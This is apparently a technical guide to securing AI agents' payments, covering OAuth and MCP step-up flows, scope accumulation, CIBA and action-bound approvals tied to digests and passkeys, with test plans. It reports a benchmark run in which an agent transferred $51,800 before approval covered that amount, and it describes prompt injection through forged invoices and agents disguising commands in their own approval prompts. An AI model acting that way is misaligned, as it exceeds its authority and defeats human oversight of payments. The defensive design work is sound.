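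A badly chosen requirement can trap the client in a loop of refusals, and the protocol doesn't stop a service from requiring something no user can provide. One of Bertocci and Campbell's examples sets max_age to five seconds, so an agent that took six seconds to collect its new token and retry would be refused again for the same reason. A similar loop could start if the bookkeeper doesn't have the kind of key the service requires. In that case, the authorisation server should return the error unmet_authentication_requirements instead of issuing another token that the service will reject.

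A fresh sign-in shows that the bookkeeper was present at 17:02, but not that she wants this payment. Any other payment the agent requests before 17:07 passes the same check. The agent could also sign in with a saved password, unless the firm uses acr_values to require a key that the bookkeeper has to touch.

Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could abuse the protocol to trigger sign-in prompts. This is more concerning with agents because they often connect to tools that other people run. If a service's refusals demand stronger proof from only some users, an attacker can also work out which accounts are worth targeting.

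### When the token lacks the permission

The July 2026 edition of the Model Context Protocol has a procedure with a very similar name, the Step-Up Authorization Flow. It covers a client that already has a valid token but needs another scope. If the invoice agent tries to pay a supplier with a token that has only read scopes, the accounting server should reply:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
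  scope="payments:create"
```

The client then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the missing scope from the refusal.
2. It combines that scope with the scopes it requested earlier.
3. It asks the authorisation server for a token with the combined set, which normally means asking the user to consent.
4. It retries the original payment, but no more than a few times, and then treats the refusal as permanent.

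The protocol doesn't define "a few". Clients should also record which permissions they have tried to obtain for each operation, so that the same failure doesn't trigger repeated consent screens.

If a payment requires both ledger:write and payments:create, the server should list both in one refusal. Otherwise the bookkeeper consents to the first scope, the retry fails, and she has to consent again. A client working for a user should try to get the missing scopes by asking for consent, but a program acting only for itself may give up immediately.

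### Why permissions accumulate

Step 2 only ever adds scopes. If R is the set the client requested before and C is the set in the new refusal,

new request = R ∪ C

The invoice agent's day might then look like this:

| Time | What the agent tries | Scopes the refusal lists | Scopes the client requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Open an invoice and its purchase order | invoices:read, orders:read | invoices:read, orders:read |
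| 10:00 | Assign the invoice to a budget line | ledger:write | invoices:read, orders:read, ledger:write |
| 16:00 | Pay the invoice | payments:create | invoices:read, orders:read, ledger:write, payments:create |

From 16:00, every request to open an invoice carries a token that can also create payments. Each added scope had a good reason, but the agent now holds every scope it has needed that day. Unless something else removes these scopes, they become standing authority.

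The combined set can include scopes that the firm has already refused. Suppose the client asked for suppliers:write at 09:00 because of a carelessly configured server, and the firm's authorisation server withheld it. The flow combines the new scope with those the client previously *requested*, so the client will ask for suppliers:write again at 10:00 and at 16:00. Elsewhere, the specification advises combining the new scope with those previously *granted*, which would avoid the problem. Until the wording is consistent, the authorisation server has to apply the firm's limit to every request.

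Clients accumulate scopes because replacing them caused a different failure. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an endless loop that its developers encountered under an earlier edition. Their server listed only the scope that each operation needed, as MCP's security guidance recommended, and the client replaced its old scopes with the new one. In the invoice agent's case, such a client would lose invoices:read when it gained payments:create, then lose payments:create when it regained invoices:read. Another part of the specification contradicted the security guidance by recommending that servers repeat the scopes already granted. The July edition makes the client responsible for combining old and new scopes, a change that Descope identifies as proposal SEP-2350.

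RFC 9470 describes a better approach for agents, in which a client can keep its old token alongside the new one and choose between them for each call. If a service requires a strong sign-in and a short-lived token for special requests, using that token for everything would cause frequent sign-in prompts. The RFC adds that least privilege already requires similar choices among tokens with different scopes.

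The invoice agent's client could keep one token with the two read scopes for its 360 reads and get a second with only payments:create. The MCP flow recommends combining scopes so that the client doesn't lose permissions it still needs, but keeping the old token also prevents that loss. The client has to record what each token is for, because OAuth clients are not supposed to read a token's contents.

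This mainly protects against stolen tokens. Someone who copies the token from a read request can read invoices but can't pay anyone. It does much less against a malicious invoice. If hidden text in the invoice gets the agent to request a payment, the client will use the payment token, as designed.

### Why a wider scope can't fix an old sign-in

At 17:00 the agent's token already includes payments:create, so no permission is missing. But an MCP server has no standard way to request a newer sign-in, and its builder may be tempted to send insufficient_scope because clients recognize it.

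If the refusal lists payments:create, the client requests a scope it already has. The authorisation server may see that the bookkeeper consented to it earlier and issue a new token from her open session without prompting her. The new token's auth_time is still 09:00, so the service refuses each retry until the client reaches its retry limit.

The builder might then invent a scope such as payments:confirmed to force a consent screen. The bookkeeper clicks "Allow" and the payment goes through. But the new scope stays in the token, so the agent already has it the next time her sign-in is too old. The builder then has to invent another scope or let the payment through. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) makes the same objection: an agent that responds to such a refusal by getting broader scopes has gained privileges because nobody was watching. WorkOS sells sign-in software, including a product for this problem,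 but the argument doesn't depend on that product.

As with User Account Control, a click shows only that somebody is at the computer, but here it also gives the agent a lasting permission.

A more acceptable workaround is for the authorisation server to require a new sign-in whenever it issues payments:create, and to issue that scope only in a five-minute token that the client can't renew. This works if the client requests the payment token separately. If the client follows MCP's usual advice, it includes payments:create in every later request, and the bookkeeper has to sign in again even when the agent only needs another read scope. The server also can't limit the rule to payments above €1,000, because the scope doesn't include the amount.

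The opposite mistake does less damage. If the token lacks `payments:create` and the client asks the bookkeeper to sign in again, the service will still refuse the request after she does. The agent gains no extra permission, but she has signed in again needlessly.

| | Step-up authentication | Step-up authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The user's sign-in is too old or too weak | The token lacks a scope |
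| Standard | RFC 9470 | MCP's flow, using OAuth's existing error |
| Refusal | 401, insufficient_user_authentication | 403, insufficient_scope |
| What the refusal specifies | acr_values, max_age or both | The scopes needed |
| What the user does | Signs in again | Consents to more access |
| What should change in the new token | auth_time, and the kind of sign-in if required | The list of scopes |

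### Whether MCP has adopted RFC 9470

As of October 2026, the Model Context Protocol hasn't adopted RFC 9470. The July edition of the specification doesn't list it among the standards it builds on. That edition also doesn't use `insufficient_user_authentication`, `acr_values`, `max_age` or `auth_time`, as WorkOS pointed out in September. The draft of the next edition keeps the same step-up flow and doesn't use those terms either.

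Support for RFC 9470 would also fit naturally in an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The two extensions MCP lists are for programs that sign in without a user and companies that manage access centrally. The charter of MCP's authorisation group covers more detailed permissions and more informative refusals. It doesn't mention RFC 9470, but a member could still propose it.

WorkOS regards the omission as a deliberate choice to keep the protocol simple, which seems fair. The change to the protocol would be small, since MCP already provides for a refusal, a new request to the authorisation server and a limited retry. But the authorisation servers that MCP clients use would also have to support max_age, or clients could not act on the refusal.

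In the meantime, a server can use the URL mode of MCP's elicitation feature to pause a tool call and give the user a web address to open in her browser. The accounting service could send the bookkeeper to its own page, use max_age to require a new sign-in there, and then let the agent retry.

The server must verify who opens the link. WorkOS describes an attack from the specification in which Alice starts a request and tricks Bob into completing it, which attaches his access to her account. The server can prevent this by checking that the user in the browser is the user identified in the agent's token. Servers must not use this feature as a substitute for MCP's own authorisation. WorkOS thinks that confirming an already authorised user is different, but acknowledges that the specification doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

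### Reaching a user who has left

Both kinds of step-up normally go through the user's browser. This works when the bookkeeper is at the computer, but at 17:00 she may be on a train while the agent runs on a server. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation finalised in 2021, lets a client start the request and the user answer it on her phone. "Backchannel" means the client contacts the authorisation server directly rather than through a browser.

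1. The client authenticates itself to the authorisation server and requests a token for the bookkeeper. It supplies something that identifies her, such as her email address, and the scopes it wants. It can also supply acr_values and a short "binding message" for her phone to display.
2. The authorisation server replies with a request identifier and an expiry time.
3. The server contacts her phone, where she authenticates and approves or refuses the request.
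4. The client obtains the result in one of three ways. It can ask repeatedly ("poll"), wait for a notice that the result is ready ("ping") or have the server deliver the tokens directly ("push").
5. If she approved, the client retries the payment with the new token.

By default, a polling client waits at least five seconds between checks. If the bookkeeper takes 12 minutes to answer, the client may check up to 144 times, but she sees only one prompt. If she refuses or the request expires, the client receives an error and the supplier remains unpaid.

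A CIBA request contains scopes and leads to a sign-in, so a firm can use it to ask for a fresher sign-in or a wider permission. But it has no max_age parameter, so the accounting service still has to check auth_time when the payment request returns. RFC 9470 describes a request through the browser, so the client's developer has to convert the service's refusal into a CIBA request. CIBA isn't among MCP's listed standards, so a firm that wants it for an MCP agent has to build or buy the connection.

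CIBA also makes it easy to interrupt people. A faulty or hijacked agent could send one prompt after another, which CISA calls "push bombing". The binding message gives limited protection because the client writes it. An agent misled by a forged invoice could describe a payment as a routine sign-in.

CIBA has an optional user code, a secret that the user gives the client before the authorisation server will send a prompt to her phone. An unattended agent would have to store the code, and could then trigger prompts at any time. The authorisation server should therefore limit how many requests the agent can make. If the bookkeeper doesn't answer in the evening, the client should leave the payment queued and ask once more in the morning.

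### What clients support

Support for the missing-scope refusal is growing but uneven. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* explains that Claude responds to a 403 with insufficient_scope by asking the user to authorise again and then retrying the call. Claude treats any other 403 as final. If the server instead returns a successful response containing "please sign in", the language model receives that text as the tool's result and may discuss the problem, but the user gets no sign-in prompt.

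Anthropic's page refers to the November 2025 edition of MCP and describes behaviour that differs from the July rule. Claude combines the scopes in the latest refusal with those the server advertised at the start, but doesn't reliably keep scopes from earlier step-ups. Anthropic therefore advises servers to repeat any scope the user still needs, which the July edition no longer requires.

For the invoice agent, this could cause many prompts. Suppose the server advertises only the read scopes and lists only the missing scope in each refusal. The agent then loses ledger:write when it gains payments:create, and vice versa. If edits come before, between and after its ten payments, the day's 40 edits and payments form 21 alternating groups, and the bookkeeper has to consent 21 times. Under the July rule, she would consent twice. The server could also reduce the number to two by listing both scopes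 in each refusal, but the agent would then accumulate permissions as before.

Claude also stores the scopes from a refusal for up to 15 minutes, and those from a newer refusal replace them. If the agent needs two permissions at nearly the same time, or the bookkeeper returns after 20 minutes, the consent screen may not include the scope she expects.

According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, ChatGPT shows its sign-in screen only if the server declares which tools need OAuth and puts its refusal in a particular field of the tool's result. *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that this doesn't match the 403 response in MCP. A server that supports both ChatGPT and clients that use the 403 response may have to send both signals.

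OpenAI's guide also has an example that mixes up the two kinds of step-up. The request has no access token, but the error is insufficient_scope and its description is an instruction to log in. The guide suggests that authorisation servers accept a record of the user's earlier login, so that she can grant more scopes without starting again. That is sensible when a scope is missing, but if the sign-in is too old, the server has to ignore the record and make her authenticate.

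According to *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report from February, a user of version 2.4.21 of the coding tool Cursor could not grant another scope during a session and had to log out completely and consent again. This is one person's report, and Cursor may have changed since.

The libraries that developers use to build MCP software are also adding support for this flow. In June, the Ruby library's maintainers merged a change that added the client side, *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)* (koic, 2026). *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes letting TypeScript servers declare the scopes for each tool and refuse calls that lack them. It was still open in late May. Its title shortens the flow's name to "step-up auth", which could mean authentication or authorisation. The Ruby change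 calls the flow "step-up authentication", even though it concerns authorisation.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guide mentions RFC 9470. Claude responds to a 401 by starting the OAuth flow, so it might do the same when a service requests a newer sign-in, but Anthropic's guide doesn't show it passing on max_age. For organisations that manage connections centrally, Claude instead exchanges tokens silently. The accounting service could then request a newer sign-in and receive a new token without anyone signing in. It would detect this only if it checked auth_time, so a builder shouldn't assume that a new token means a new sign-in.

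### The proposals to change OAuth

Engineers have proposed standards for other parts of the problem as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after six months unless renewed.

*OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) defines an error, insufficient_authorization, for refusals that need to specify more than a scope. It comes with a 403 and can include a structured description of what is missing. In one example, a service requires authority to make a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. This description would be far more useful to the invoice agent than payments:create, but the draft doesn't define what a client should do on receiving the refusal.

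The latest version expired on 1 January 2026. Lombardo described the two greatest difficulties in a May reply to a mailing-list message. The first was defining the full range of refusals that a service might send. The second was fitting the description of a refusal into the response header, where space is limited, because MCP and other protocols use the body for their own messages.

Later proposals each address a smaller part of the problem. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) covers only additional approval for a particular operation, including requests that come through an agent. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (2026) covers how a client can learn which details a service accepts in Rich Authorization Requests, an existing OAuth extension for describing detailed permissions. The narrower approach seems more likely to succeed, given what Lombardo reported,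 but both proposals are still drafts.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), a proposal from two Huawei engineers, tries to avoid repeated refusals. Each tool advertises the scopes it needs. The agent plans its work, collects the scopes for every step that uses the same authorisation server, removes duplicates and asks the user once. This reduces the number of prompts and prevents a job from stopping halfway because a permission is missing. MCP has no standard way to advertise scopes for each tool, although OpenAI's guide has its own.

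The drawback of scope aggregation is that the agent gets its most powerful permission at the beginning. If the invoice agent starts at 09:00, makes its first payment at 16:00 and finishes at 17:00, it has payments:create for one hour under MCP's flow and for eight hours with aggregation. It finishes with the same scopes in both cases, but with aggregation it could already make payments while it was reading the first invoice.

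Jia and Peng acknowledge this risk, which they call residual privilege. They recommend that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke the last one when the work ends. But an agent can only give up permissions it has finished with, so this doesn't help with a permission it won't need until the last hour. They claim their method preserves least privilege, which is true of the job as a whole but not of each step.

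They also warn that users may approve a long list of scopes without understanding it. They suggest grouping the list by step, and allow authorisation servers to require a separate acknowledgement for high-risk permissions. The invoice agent could reasonably request its read scopes and ledger:write together in the morning, and request payments:create only when it has an invoice to pay. Requesting scopes in advance also requires the agent to know its plan, and an agent that reads unfamiliar invoices often doesn't know what it will need to do.

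### Testing both refusals

The reviewer uses a copy of the firm's systems and a payment that would otherwise pass every rule. To test whether the service rejects an old sign-in, the reviewer gives the agent a token with payments:create and an auth_time of 09:00. The client renews the token at 16:55 and requests the payment at 17:00. The service should refuse with a 401 and a max_age of 300, and the balance should not change. The reviewer then has the authorisation server issue another token from the open session, without a prompt, and a payment request with that token should fail too. After the bookkeeper signs in again, the client retries within five minutes, and the payment should succeed.

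If the service's clients don't support RFC 9470, the refusal may look different, but the payment should still fail until the bookkeeper has signed in on the service's own page.

To test how the system handles a missing permission, the reviewer has the bookkeeper sign in and immediately requests the payment with a token that has only the read scopes. The service should reply with a 403 that lists payments:create. The reviewer declines the consent request and confirms that the client gives up after a few attempts, then repeats the test and consents. This time the payment should succeed, and the new token should contain no scope that the firm's policy excludes.

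The two tests should also work in combination:

| Age of sign-in | Is payments:create in the token? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Yes | Payment succeeds |
| 8 hours | Yes | 401, asking for a new sign-in |
| 1 minute | No | 403, asking for the scope |
| 8 hours | No | Refusal until the agent has both |

For the last row, RFC 9470 lets the service include the missing scope in its 401, so the bookkeeper can get the new sign-in and the new scope in one visit to the authorisation server. Whether she makes one visit or two, the reviewer should try the payment with only the new scope and again with only the new sign-in, and both attempts should fail.

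## Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose the bookkeeper signs in again at 17:02, and the agent's token includes payments:create. At 17:03 the agent asks to pay €4,800 to Kessler Packaging, a supplier the firm has never used. The sign-in is a minute old and the scope is right, so the request passes both checks. A request for €48,000, or one with a fraudster's account number, would also pass, because neither check covers the amount or the payee.

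Asking somebody to approve a payment helps only if the service ties the approval to that payment's details. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on work in a simulated bank, records a run in which an agent needed a manager's approval before releasing funds. The manager approved $43,650 at 09:25. The agent then found evidence for releasing $51,800, submitted a new request, and saw at 09:37 that the request was still pending. Just over a minute later, the agent transferred $51,800, and the simulated bank accepted it.

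The manager approved the larger sum three minutes after the transfer, but the run still scored zero because the approval had to come first. In another run, the agent waited for approval of the full $51,800 and got full marks. A payment service shouldn't rely on the agent to wait for approval.

### What the approval has to guarantee

An action-bound approval is valid only for one action with exactly the details the approver saw. It has to meet five requirements:

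- The agent can't produce it. If the owner approves by typing "yes" in a chat that the agent can also write to, the agent can answer for her.
- Trusted code writes what the approver reads. This means ordinary software that the agent can't alter.
- It covers every detail of the action, including ones that seem minor, such as which of the firm's accounts the money comes from.
- It expires, so the agent can't keep it until circumstances have changed.
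- It works once. Otherwise the agent could use one approval to pay Kessler €4,800 every week.

Dynamic linking, the European rule for remote payments, ties a payment code to the amount and payee. The rule doesn't apply if the firm uses an exempt corporate payment system, and it doesn't cover other agent actions, such as deleting a contract or emailing out a customer list.

Coding agents often fail the requirement for trusted text because they write their own approval requests, as Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes*. An attacker who controls the agent can describe a harmless command while a different one runs, or add so much filler that the dangerous part scrolls off the screen. The security company Checkmarx disclosed this weakness in 2025. According to Weng, the vendors Checkmarx notified considered the problem outside the threats they defend against.

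*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers, with no human participants. The models caught 98 per cent of bad requests when they read trusted descriptions and 30 per cent when they read the agent's own. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless near misses, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. People may gain less from better descriptions, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study still approved many unsafe requests when they had fuller information.

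### Building one for €4,800

The firm's payment service can create the approval, provided it runs on a computer the agent can't control. The owner approves on her phone:

1. The agent asks the service to pay Kessler's invoice.
2. The service looks up every detail, writes the request in a fixed form and stores it.
3. The service computes the request's digest, a short value that acts as a fingerprint of the text.
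4. The owner's phone opens a page that the service has written from the stored request. It shows the payee and the amount.
5. She confirms with her fingerprint, and a passkey on the phone signs a challenge containing the digest.
6. The service checks the signature and the expiry time, marks the approval as used, and pays the stored request.

The stored request might look like this, with invented values:

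```
{
  "action": "pay",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "amount": "4800.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T17:30:00Z",
  "from_account": "firm-main",
  "invoice": "INV-2217",
  "payee_iban": "DE02100100109307118603",
  "payee_name": "Kessler Packaging",
  "request_id": "r-8f31"
}
```

The request needs a fixed form because two programs can write it differently, for example by putting the currency before the amount, which would produce different digests. RFC 8785 is a standard that puts the fields in a set order and removes unnecessary spaces. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a protocol for online shopping, requires this standard for all its JSON data. RFC 8785 doesn't standardise the values themselves. The texts "4800" and "4800.00" remain different, so the payment service has to choose one way of writing amounts and keep to it.

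The service then calculates

h = SHA-256(request in fixed form)

challenge = n ‖ h

where SHA-256 is a standard function that produces a 256-bit digest, n is a random number that the service uses only once, and ‖ means that one value follows the other. Nobody knows a practical way to find two requests with the same SHA-256 digest.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that people normally use to sign in without a password. The owner's phone signs with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key, which can't make signatures. The signed data includes the challenge and identifies the website that requested the signature. The service should also check that the response shows the phone verified a fingerprint or PIN, since a tap alone is weaker evidence of who was holding the phone.

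The private key has to stay out of the agent's reach. A passkey that also works on the agent's computer, with a PIN saved in a file there, wouldn't meet this requirement.

This arrangement also gives better evidence than the bank's code described earlier. The bank and the phone share a secret key, so the bank could have computed the code itself. Only the owner's device can make the signature used here, and an auditor can check it with the public key. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's IETF draft rather than an agreed standard, proposes a record of this kind that people outside the firm could verify.

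The service pays from its own stored copy, so the agent cannot change the payment details after the approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that works this way for any tool. The system saves the tool's name and all its parameters, and continues from that copy once somebody approves. Meanwhile, the agent receives an identifier for the pending request and can work on other tasks. The invoice agent could keep matching invoices while the owner finishes a meeting.

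To make the approval work only once, the service has to mark it as used before contacting the bank. Otherwise, two copies of the request could arrive together and both go through. If the connection fails partway, the payment may or may not have gone out, so the service should check with the bank before trying again.

Some systems let the approver change an action as well as accept or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, as an example. If the owner corrects the amount to €4,500 on her phone, the service has to write a new request, compute a new digest and ask her to sign again.

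### What the owner sees and what her phone signs

A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, and the owner couldn't interpret a digest if she saw one. She relies on what the page shows. If the agent could write that page, it could show her a bill for €48 while her phone signed the digest of a €4,800 payment. Her signature would be valid, so the service would pay the €4,800.

The digest therefore guarantees only that the service pays the request the phone signed. Trusted code has to make the page match that request. Banking devices and hardware wallets, which people use to approve cryptocurrency transfers, solve this with their own screens. Weng explains that the details go straight from a secure chip to the screen, so software on the computer can't change them on the way. A page on a phone is less secure, but still much better than a message written by the agent.

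For Kessler's invoice, the page could show that the firm is about to pay €4,800.00 from its main account to Kessler Packaging, with the full account number and the invoice number. The service can add from its own records that the firm has never paid this account. If the page also includes the agent's explanation, it should clearly label it as the agent's.

### Changing a detail after the owner signs

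Suppose the service requires the agent to resend the payment details with the approval. The service recalculates the digest from those details and compares it with the digest the owner's phone signed. The digests in the table are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| What the agent sends | Digest | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| The approved request | 7c1e90ab | Pays €4,800 |
| The same fields in another order | 7c1e90ab | Pays €4,800, because the fixed form is identical |
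| An amount of "4900.00" | b05f3d17 | Refuses |
| One different digit in the account number | 2e88c4f0 | Refuses |
| An amount of "4800" | e6a1072c | Refuses, although the sum is the same |

The last refusal is inconvenient but safe. The service can avoid it by converting every amount to two decimal places before computing the digest.

An identical request can have a different effect if it refers to information that has changed since the approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent". For example, if the request said only "pay supplier 4417" and the service looked up the account number at the moment of payment, somebody could change the supplier's bank details after the owner approved, and the digest would still match. The stored request avoids this by including the account number. Default values can cause the same problem, as can a search whose results change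 between the approval and the action. The paper's remedy, EffectGuard, first does a trial run of a risky action to find out what it would do.

An approval can also specify what must still be true when the action runs. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides on authorisation, the approval for a make-up quiz lists the student, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions, and it applies only if the quiz is still unpublished and nobody has attempted it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) extends this to the action's result. When a user approves the cancellation of an order's unshipped items, the paper's system, EffectMatch, records which items to cancel, the refund due and the requirement that the shipped items stay as they are. For the invoice agent, the service could check that the invoice is still unpaid, in case the bookkeeper paid it by hand while the request was waiting.

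### Putting the details in an OAuth request

Firms that already use OAuth don't have to invent their own format. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, add a parameter called authorization_details for permissions that a scope can't express. Their introduction gives the example of transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. Adapted from their sample credit transfer, the request for Kessler's invoice would be:

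```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": {
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount": "4800.00"
    },
    "creditorName": "Kessler Packaging",
    "creditorAccount": {
      "iban": "DE02100100109307118603"
    },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "INV-2217"
  }
]
```

The "type" field determines which other fields the authorisation server expects. The server must refuse the request if it doesn't recognise the type, or if a field is missing, unknown or invalid. Otherwise it shows the user the details and asks for her consent. If she consents, the server issues a token associated with those details and makes the details available to the payment service, which compares them with the payment the agent tries to make.

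The user can also fill in a detail the agent left open, such as which account to pay from. The payment service therefore has to enforce the details in the token, which may differ from those in the agent's original request.

The client can also send the request through CIBA, so the owner can answer it on her phone. This is safer than relying on CIBA's binding message, whose wording the client chooses, because the server can interpret each field and display the amount in the request. But the client still supplies the values, so the payment service has to check that the agent later pays the account the owner approved.

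A browser normally carries the request to the authorisation server, and something on the user's computer could alter it on the way. If tampering is a concern, Lodderstedt and colleagues require clients to protect the details by signing the request or sending it directly to the server beforehand.

RFC 9396 doesn't make the permission single-use. The sample token is valid for an hour, so an agent holding one like it could pay Kessler €4,800 several times unless the payment service stopped it. The sample includes a transaction identifier for tracing, which the service could also use to recognise a repeated payment.

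The standard also has no general method for deciding whether one set of details grants more than another. Permission to read one folder is clearly narrower than permission to read two, but account numbers can't be ranked this way. Each service has to write its own rules, and for a payment the safest rule is to require an exact match. Clients and servers also have to agree in advance on the fields for each type.

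### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies action-bound approval to online shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses the term "mandates" for signed approvals. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the contents of the basket. A payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for those contents. The merchant signs the checkout, and both mandates contain the checkout's digest, which links them to that one purchase.

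AP2's *Flow Examples* describes what happens when the user is present. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", which shows her their contents, authenticates her and signs them. Neither the trusted surface nor the code that verifies the mandates can use a language model. The agent then sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her card details and receives a payment token. Before charging her, the merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current basket, and the two won't match if the agent has swapped an item.

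AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key instead of the user's, if the other companies have put that provider on a list they trust. A merchant then has to rely on the provider's claim that the user agreed, and a dispute between the user and the provider would be harder to settle.

AP2 can also work while the user is away. She signs "open" mandates that limit what the agent may buy and include the agent's public key so that another program can't use them. The agent then chooses a purchase and signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and payment companies check them against her limits. If they can't tell whether the purchase fits, they can return an error that brings her back to approve it directly. Unless that happens, she has approved only a range of purchases, much as Conleash's boundaries approve a range of tool calls, and hasn't seen the actual payment.

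Open mandates also make single use harder to guarantee. Under the specification, the agent is not supposed to reuse one until it gets a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the payment companies would be wise to keep their own record of which open mandates the agent has used.

The invoice agent couldn't easily use AP2 today. Kessler would have to send a signed checkout, but most small suppliers email a PDF. Working groups at FIDO are due to continue standardising AP2, so the protocol may still change.

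### Microsoft's design

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that runs between an agent's MCP client and the servers that provide its tools. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the toolkit applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, denies it or requires approval. A design document, Architecture Decision Record (ADR) 0030, covers what happens when a call needs approval.

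In the design Kodathala and colleagues describe, the toolkit converts the action to the fixed form defined in RFC 8785 and computes a digest of it. The approval works only once, when the action runs, and the toolkit refuses the action if it can't validate the approval. Each log entry includes a digest of the previous one, so that later alterations can be detected. The design also doesn't allow a language model's output to count as a human approval.

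Microsoft lets each firm decide how to show the request to a person and where that person responds, and the approver doesn't sign the digest. If a firm sent the request to the agent's own chat window, the agent could therefore approve its own request, even though the approval is single-use and tied to one exact action. Microsoft's index of these documents, *Architecture Decision Records*, stops at ADR-0029, so it doesn't show whether the company has formally accepted this one.

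### Consent Integrity for coding agents

Weng deals with a harder case, the commands run by a coding agent. A payment has a few fields that anyone can read, but a command's effects may be hidden, for example when a download address is encoded to look like random letters. Showing a person the exact command doesn't help if they can't interpret it.

Weng proposes a property called Consent Integrity, which has four conditions. A mediator outside the agent must describe the real action to the user. The description must include the facts that matter for security, such as whether the command deletes files or sends data over the network. The user must read and answer through a channel that the agent can't write to. No other action can run under that approval. Since no program can interpret every command, the mediator must label those it can't interpret "uninspectable" and ask the user about them.

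The prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It analyses commands, writes the descriptions and ties each approval to a digest. Weng assumes that the secure channel to the user and the barrier that forces every action through the mediator already exist, so the prototype doesn't include them.

For the main test, Weng turned GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, into 1,330 harmful commands. The prototype flagged 90.0 per cent of them, 405 because it identified a specific danger and 792 because it couldn't interpret them. It let the other 133 through without a prompt, all of them involving programs on its list of trusted tools. Not all of these were serious misses. Eight did harmless things such as creating a folder, and 85 wrote to temporary directories.

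A second test used 28,798 ordinary commands from tldr, a collection of examples for 6,503 tools. The prototype asked for approval on 95.9 per cent of them and marked 87.0 per cent as uninspectable, usually because the tool wasn't on the trusted list. Weng presents this as a trade-off, since adding tools to the list reduces approval requests but lets more misuse through.

The collection probably overstates the number of prompts a developer would see, because it includes examples for thousands of obscure tools and most people use a few dozen. A firm could put those few dozen on the trusted list, but would then risk an attacker misusing one of them.

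In one of Weng's smaller tests, the prototype exposed or flagged all 22 attacks, but this is weak evidence because Weng designed both the attacks and the defence. In three further cases, the agent swapped the action after approval, and the prototype refused each time. Three cases are enough to show that the digest comparison works, but not that an agent couldn't bypass the mediator. No people took part in any of the tests.

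Weng's four conditions don't include expiry or single use. They prevent a different action from running under an approval, but an agent that made the approved €4,800 payment twice would satisfy all four.

| Design | Who gives the approval | Who writes what the approver reads | What it covers | What prevents a second use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9396 | The user, through the authorisation server | The authorisation server | The fields defined for that type of request | Nothing in the standard |
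| AP2, with the user present | The user's key, or the agent provider's | A trusted surface without a language model | The merchant's signed checkout | The link to one checkout |
| Microsoft's ADR 0030 | Whoever the firm chooses | Whatever software the firm chooses | A digest of the action | The toolkit uses up the approval when the action runs |
| Consent Integrity | The user, over a channel that Weng assumes is secure | The mediator | A digest of the action | Nothing in the four conditions |

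The firm could use RFC 9396 to describe the €4,800 payment and Microsoft's rule to use up the approval, but it would still need to add the page on the owner's phone and the signature.

### When the payment is harmful and the page is accurate

As with dynamic linking, a person can still approve a harmful action that the page describes accurately. If a fraudster has invented Kessler Packaging and the owner assumes the bookkeeper ordered the goods, every check succeeds and the firm loses €4,800.

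Weng also accepts this limit and guarantees only that the description matches the action, not that the reader understands it. Approval fatigue makes the problem worse.

The payment service can show the owner facts that the invoice can't influence. It could search the firm's purchase orders itself and report that it found none for Kessler. It shouldn't rely on the agent for this, because a forged invoice might have misled the agent into believing that an order exists. For a first payment to a supplier, the owner can also phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

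Listing an action's exact details in an approval prompt can also obscure what the action completes, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the external auditor. Their proposed prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, therefore states the consequence of the pending action first. This is rarely necessary for payments, but it is necessary when an agent sends files to outsiders.

### Testing an approval by altering one detail

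The reviewer uses a copy of the firm's systems and has the agent request the €4,800 payment. The owner approves it on her phone. The reviewer pauses the service before it pays, changes one detail, and lets it continue. Each row of the table starts with a new request and a new approval.

| What the reviewer does after the approval | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The bank receives one payment of €4,800 |
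| Has the agent resubmit the request with an amount of €4,900 | The bank never receives a payment of €4,900 |
| Has the agent resubmit it with one digit of the account number changed | Nothing reaches the altered account |
| Changes Kessler's bank details in the firm's records | Nothing reaches the new account |
| Lets the payment finish, then has the agent present the approval again | The bank receives no second payment |
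| Moves the service's clock past the expiry time | The bank receives nothing |

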